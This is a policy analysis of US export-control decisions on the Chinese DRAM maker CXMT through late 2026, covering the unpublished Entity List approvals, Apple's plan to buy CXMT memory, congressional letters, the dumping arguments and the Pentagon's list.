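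The United States and China had announced that deal in Geneva on the same day as the senators' letter. They agreed to lower their tariffs on each other for 90 days while they negotiated a more lasting agreement. Some officials argued that new listings could upset the talks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers*. The administration was still willing to list Chinese companies in general. In March it had added about 80 entities, including 11 in China that BIS tied to AI and supercomputing for the military.

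In late September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed ones. The rule combined the shares of several listed owners, so two with 25 percent each would be enough. China announced broad new export controls on rare earths in October. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, then met in Busan, South Korea, on October 30, and both governments suspended their new measures for a year. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) describes the American suspension as part of an exchange.

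The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension of the affiliates rule in a television interview, and the White House published a one-sentence description two days later, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff (2025) noted with some surprise. BIS issued the formal rule afterwards. *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2025) estimated that the suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications over the year. That is a small number for a rule that the two presidents bargained over, but it probably understates the effect, because many exporters do not apply when they expect a refusal.

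The Affiliates Rule was originally due to return automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postponed this until after January 10, 2027. China also extended some of its concessions. It suspended its export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Its near-ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in chips and weapons, to the United States will remain suspended until January 27, according to 王's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

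The Affiliates Rule would not have put CXMT on the Entity List, and the rule's suspension does not prevent BIS from listing CXMT by name. CXMT stayed off the list after October 2025 because of a decision not to use that power.

### More than 100 unpublished names

That decision became public on June 16, 2026. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* cited two people familiar with the matter who said the End-User Review Committee had approved CXMT for the Entity List in 2025. The committee had also approved the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others, but the Commerce Department had not published any of the listings. One source said at least 75 were Chinese entities that made advanced chips or chipmaking equipment or developed AI models.

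Several of the other cases had little to do with memory or AI models. Some Chinese companies were due for listing because they had supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. Officials had also identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, and had named makers of drones and robot dogs for the Chinese military as potential targets.

The United States had not added anyone to the Entity List since October 2025. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Reuters that this was the longest gap in more than a decade. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, had tried since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies because he feared escalating tensions with Beijing.

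BIS would not comment on CXMT or DeepSeek and did not directly answer questions about the lack of new listings. It said in a statement that it used "many policy and enforcement tools, including the Entity List", every day to combat bad actors, although it had added nothing to the list for eight months.

The account of the vote and of Kessler's motive depends on anonymous sources, but it fits the public record. Additions to the Entity List stopped in the same month as the Busan meeting, and because there is no deadline for publication, the head of BIS could hold back an approved listing indefinitely. The date of the vote on CXMT and the terms of its entry are not public, so it is not known whether the committee applied the Foreign Direct Product Rule to the company, as the senators had asked.

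BIS resumed adding companies to the list in November 2026, but CXMT was not among them. It listed the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other firms over the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). All seven companies are in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and their entries all carry a presumption of denial. The committee and BIS could evidently still complete strict listings for companies outside China.

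### Restraint and its critics

The administration has not publicly defended holding the names back, but there is a reasonable case for it. China dominates the supply of rare earths, which American defence, car and chipmaking companies need. It could cut them off within weeks, and the United States would need years to replace them. Listing CXMT would bring slower and less certain benefits, because other rules already restrict much of what it buys. An unpublished name is also easier to bargain with than a published one, because the committee must agree unanimously to remove a company from the list.

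Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, said the pause showed that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". Luck compared the list to a game of whack-a-mole and thought the pause was probably letting American technology reach adversaries. Reuters also described a broader failure by BIS to issue rules. Early in 2025 the bureau had promised to replace a Biden-era regulation on AI chip exports, but more than a year later it had published no replacement and was not enforcing the old one.

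BIS has issued at least one important rule since then, a November 2026 restriction on remote access to advanced AI chips through data centres in third countries. But BIS (2026) said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed it to act. This and the Treasury Secretary's announcement of the Affiliates Rule suspension suggest that BIS does not make the largest export control decisions alone, and that Kessler may not have been free to publish CXMT's name even if he had wanted to.

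The critics are more persuasive about the list as a whole than about CXMT. Every American toolmaker knows CXMT and has to follow the factory rules when dealing with it. A small company that sells parts for Russian drones may look like any other customer, and one of Reuters' sources said this made listing such firms even more important. The government could have published those names and withheld CXMT's, though Beijing might have objected to them too.

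Fear of Chinese retaliation had some basis. After the Pentagon added more companies to its own list in June 2026, China barred exports of dual-use goods to ten American entities, including two rare-earth producers, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). But the truce survived, and both governments extended parts of it that November. An Entity List entry for CXMT might have provoked a stronger response because, unlike the Pentagon's list, it would directly restrict the company's supplies.

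## June to December 2026: the memory shortage, the dumping argument and pressure on Lutnick

AI data centres bought so much memory in 2026 that other buyers ran short. AI servers need ordinary DRAM as well as HBM, and a gigabyte of HBM uses much more factory capacity than a gigabyte of phone or laptop memory. As Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron shifted production to HBM, they had less capacity left for other buyers, and a new plant takes more than a year to build. Apple added $200 or more to the price of some Macs and iPads, according to The Next Web's *The US told Apple not to buy Chinese memory chips*, and makers of cars and medical devices asked Washington for help. The shortage helped raise Micron's market value to $1.27 trillion in June, briefly more than Meta's or Tesla's.

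Apple looked to China for extra supply. Early in the summer it asked the Commerce Department to assure it that CXMT would not be added to the Entity List, The Next Web reports, and it was also testing chips from YMTC, which was already listed. By August, Apple was testing CXMT's memory in iPhones and MacBooks and wanted White House approval to use it in products sold in China, according to Semafor's *Apple tests Chinese memory chips* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. HP and Acer were already shipping laptops with CXMT memory to customers outside the United States, according to The Standard's *Trump Administration urges Apple not to buy memory chips from China*.

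A listing could disrupt CXMT's production and make it harder for Apple's engineers to share technical data with the company, so the request for an assurance made commercial sense.

### The letter from Moolenaar and Whitesides

John Moolenaar and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, urged Howard Lutnick to refuse. The House Select Committee on China released their July 14 letter, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026), on July 16. The lawmakers argued that China was about to do in memory what it had done in solar panels, steel, telecommunications equipment and electric cars. They described a pattern in which subsidized companies enter a market at artificially low prices, foreign rivals cut investment or leave, and Beijing then uses the resulting dependence to extract concessions. They expected Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron to lose revenue they needed for new factories if American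 companies switched to Chinese memory, even just for the length of the shortage.

They also warned that a company that relies on CXMT's chips has a reason to help CXMT improve and to lobby for looser controls on the equipment CXMT uses. Apple's request about the Entity List was already close to this kind of lobbying.

The lawmakers also made the military argument in a new form, writing that every purchase would "directly subsidize" the Chinese army's development of a dual-use technology. This overstates the case, because a customer who pays the market price is not giving a subsidy, and the lawmakers named no military buyer of CXMT's chips. They relied on the Pentagon's designation and on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which they said requires every Chinese entity to cooperate with the armed forces. The argument from military-civil fusion would apply equally to any Chinese supplier.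 It is easier to defend the more modest claim that Apple's money would help pay for CXMT's research, including its work on HBM.

The lawmakers asked for three things:

- BIS should strengthen YMTC's entry on the Entity List and "expedite a formal review" of CXMT. Reuters had reported a month earlier that the End-User Review Committee had approved CXMT in 2025, so the missing step was probably publication.
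- The administration should forbid American companies to buy memory from CXMT, YMTC or any other company on the Entity List or the Pentagon's list for use in AI systems, data centres, federal information technology or critical infrastructure.
- Washington should work with South Korea, Japan and the European Union to keep CXMT and YMTC out of allied supply chains.

The lawmakers had to request a purchase ban separately because the Entity List controls what companies send to CXMT, not what they buy from it. In its headline, the committee urged Lutnick to "hold firm" on a "Chinese memory chips ban", but no general ban existed. The lawmakers' proposed ban might not have stopped Apple from buying CXMT's chips, because a consumer phone is neither a data centre nor critical infrastructure and would count as an AI system only on a broad reading.

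### Seven senators and an objection without a rule

On July 29 seven senators wrote to Apple, led by Chuck Schumer and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. The Democrats Jeanne Shaheen and Andy Kim and the Republicans Mike Crapo, James Risch and Pete Ricketts also signed. The U.S. Senate's *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC Memory Producers* (2026) asked Cook to commit by August 21 to keeping CXMT and YMTC memory out of every Apple product. As Bloomberg's *Senators Warn Apple not to Buy Memory from Chinese Companies* (2026) points out, the senators objected even to using it in devices sold only in China. They argued that once a part has passed Apple's tests, the company needs only one purchasing decision to use it in devices sold elsewhere. They reminded Cook that Apple had evaluated YMTC's flash memory for the iPhone in 2022 and had backed away after Congress took an interest.

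Four of the seven senators represent states where Micron or SK Hynix is building. The senators openly cited the workers on these projects as a reason for Apple to stay away. Micron, which has committed about $250 billion to New York, Idaho and Virginia, was also lobbying the administration to stop Apple, according to The Next Web.

On August 14, Lutnick told the Wall Street Journal that the administration was "not in favor" of Apple's plan and that he had told the company so plainly. But he had no rule he could use to enforce this. The Next Web explains that Apple would need a licence to share product information with either Chinese company, which a customised part would require, but could buy standard memory freely. Apple's chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said that memory involves little customisation.

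An Entity List entry may not stop Apple from buying standard chips. The Next Web argued that only a listing would turn Lutnick's preference into a rule, but it also reported that Apple could buy such chips from YMTC, which has been on the list since 2022. A licence requirement could matter more for technical information, and the senators asked what specifications and product plans Apple had shared with the two companies during testing. By mid-August Apple had not said what it would do.

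### Is CXMT dumping?

Dumping means selling goods abroad below their home price or below cost. CXMT's accounts make sales below cost look unlikely. In the first nine months of 2026 it made a profit of $18.6 billion on revenue of $37.9 billion, so with the same output its prices could have fallen by about 49 percent before it made a loss.

A company-wide average can hide losses on one product or customer, and it does not show whether CXMT charges less abroad than at home. Still, what is known about CXMT's prices also weighs against the dumping claim. The U.S. Senate letter concedes that they are in some cases higher than those of its global competitors, and that CXMT had recently raised them for existing customers. Apple seems to have faced high prices too. MacTech's *Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants Apple to not use Chinese memory* (2026) relays a Korean report that CXMT wanted as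 much for its memory as Samsung gets. A supplier has little reason to undercut competitors during a shortage. Moolenaar and Whitesides offered no price figures for CXMT.

The lawmakers have a better argument about what happens when the shortage ends. The senators noted that CXMT ran heavy losses for years, survived on state capital, and became profitable only once memory was scarce. The factories it built while it was losing money will still be there when demand falls.

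Suppose a chip costs $1 in materials, power and labour, plus $1 as its share of the cost of the factory. In a glut the price drops to $1.20. The maker loses 80 cents on each chip, but it would lose $1 if it stopped, so it keeps producing. Every memory maker faces this choice, Chinese or not, which helps to explain why memory prices fall so far in a bad year. The state's role matters more in building the next factory. Micron has to persuade shareholders and lenders to pay for it after a run of losses, while a company with patient government owners may be able to build anyway. That company could then take a larger share of the market after every downturn without charging less than its rivals.

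CXMT's history gives this some support. Its capacity nearly tripled between 2022 and 2024, although the memory market was weak for part of that time. But it is doubtful that CXMT alone would cause the next glut, because it has about a tenth of the world market and the three larger makers are expanding too. It also depends less on the state than it did. By August, according to The Standard, it was China's largest company by market value, so it can probably raise private money for its next plants.

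The claim that Apple's purchases would deprive Micron of revenue during the shortage is weaker. Micron, Samsung and SK Hynix could sell nearly everything they made. If Apple bought some of CXMT's chips, CXMT's other customers would have to look elsewhere, Apple would leave some Korean or American chips for other buyers, and total supply would hardly change.

This also weakens the buyers' case, at least in the short run. A fourth supplier could protect Apple but would not relieve the shortage, and if the Korean report is right, it would not have saved Apple much money. The buyers have a stronger case over the next few years, because CXMT is one of the few companies able to add a lot of DRAM capacity, and a listing that slowed its expansion could keep memory scarce and expensive for longer. But the lawmakers fear this same added capacity, and how one judges it depends largely on how long AI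 demand lasts, which nobody in the dispute could know.

A listing would be an indirect response to dumping. American trade law allows extra duties on dumped or subsidized imports, but the government must first find that they injure or threaten a domestic industry. Present injury would be hard to show while Micron is so profitable. A listing needs no such finding, and it would target CXMT's production capacity by restricting the company's supplies. The lawmakers gave the required national security reason by arguing that AI, and through it the armed forces, would come to depend on Chinese memory.

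### The Pentagon's list and CXMT's lawsuit

Both July letters relied on the Pentagon's Section 1260H designation. In February 2026 the Pentagon published, then withdrew, a new version of the Section 1260H list that reportedly left out CXMT and YMTC. On June 8 it issued another version that included CXMT. News outlets confused the company's status by variously reporting that the Pentagon had "added", "re-added" or "kept" it.

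The new list kept CXMT, which the Pentagon had first listed in January 2025. That designation stayed in force when the department withdrew the February version, and Evertiq and the senators both describe it this way. The new list has 188 entities in total, not 188 additions as the headline of Jamison (2026), *War Department Adds 188 Entities to Chinese Military Companies List*, suggests. Tencent, one of the companies Jamison mentions, had been on the list since January 2025.

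On June 22, China banned dual-use exports to ten American entities. They include the vehicle maker Oshkosh Defense, and the order also forbids people in other countries to pass Chinese dual-use goods on to them, Xinhua reported. The same day, the finance ministry restricted 46 American firms from selling to the Chinese government, according to the South China Morning Post's *China adds 10 US firms to export control list, restricts 46 others* (2026). Beijing was responding to the new names on the Pentagon's list, and CXMT was not one of them, so this response is only a rough guide to what Beijing would do if BIS listed CXMT.

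On August 28, CXMT sued the Defense Department in a federal court in Washington, asking to be removed from the department's list. It argued that its chips meet ordinary civilian standards. This bears on whether CXMT makes military products, but it may not decide the case, because an army can use commercial memory chips and the department's stated grounds concern CXMT's ties to state bodies.

Mark Shi, a compliance lawyer in Shanghai, thought the suit would test whether broad ties of this kind are enough to make a company "military". In *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026), Shi said recent rulings involving the sensor maker Hesai, the drone maker DJI and the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec had shown that judges were willing to examine the government's evidence and grant interim relief. There is no known ruling in CXMT's own case. If CXMT won, BIS could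 still put it on the Entity List, which has a separate legal standard, but Moolenaar and Whitesides would lose one of their two grounds for a listing.

### November: Cotton's letter and the criticism of Lutnick

Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, joined the campaign on November 12, writing to Lutnick that CXMT "poses a growing risk to our economic prosperity and military superiority" (Shepardson, 2026, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*). Like Moolenaar and Whitesides, Cotton wanted more than a listing. He asked Lutnick to deny CXMT American technology and bar it from the American market.

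Lutnick was already in trouble over Nvidia. On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced his resignation after revelations of an affair with a woman American authorities suspected of spying for Beijing. She had run Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that officials suspected of helping move Nvidia's AI chips to China. China called the spying claims "groundless", and Huang was back in the job within two weeks, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

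Members of both parties had begun criticizing Lutnick before the resignation. Elizabeth Warren demanded that he and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, explain why they had not closed loopholes in the export controls. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted answers about approvals of advanced chip sales to China. Axios had reported the day before that Lutnick had stalled a crackdown on companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips. A White House official told Reuters that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

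Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, followed with a letter on November 16, as Lutnick prepared to accompany Trump to a summit in China. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), she accused the Commerce Department of resisting months of warnings about Megaspeed from the Treasury, State and Defense Departments. If she is right, Commerce was the obstacle in Megaspeed's case, but that would not show it was also the obstacle in CXMT's, where the reported motive was fear of upsetting Beijing. Most of the November criticism concerned AI processors, and CXMT came up mainly as one of the names that BIS had not published.

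### Where the listing stood in early December

BIS listed Megaspeed and the six other firms a week after Cantwell's letter. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions in Singapore, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to press reports that Bot Mutiny cites. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would take legal action. BIS did not say that any diversion had occurred. So BIS was prepared to act on risk alone, and against a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. Neither a lack of proof nor Chinese ownership can fully explain why BIS had not listed CXMT. There is no sign that BIS had published an entry for CXMT by December 5.

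There is also no sign that the MATCH Act, the April bill that covers every CXMT factory, had become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections, so Moolenaar and Cotton will lose their chairmanships in January. The Select Committee could disappear, because each new House chooses whether to renew it. When the House created the committee in 2023, all 65 votes against came from Democrats, although more than twice as many Democrats voted in favour. The demand to list CXMT does not depend on the committee, since Schumer, Warren and Whitesides have signed letters about the company. A Democratic majority would also have less reason to spare Lutnick. Its committees could subpoena him and Kessler and ask for the records of the 2025 vote, but they could not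 make BIS publish the result.
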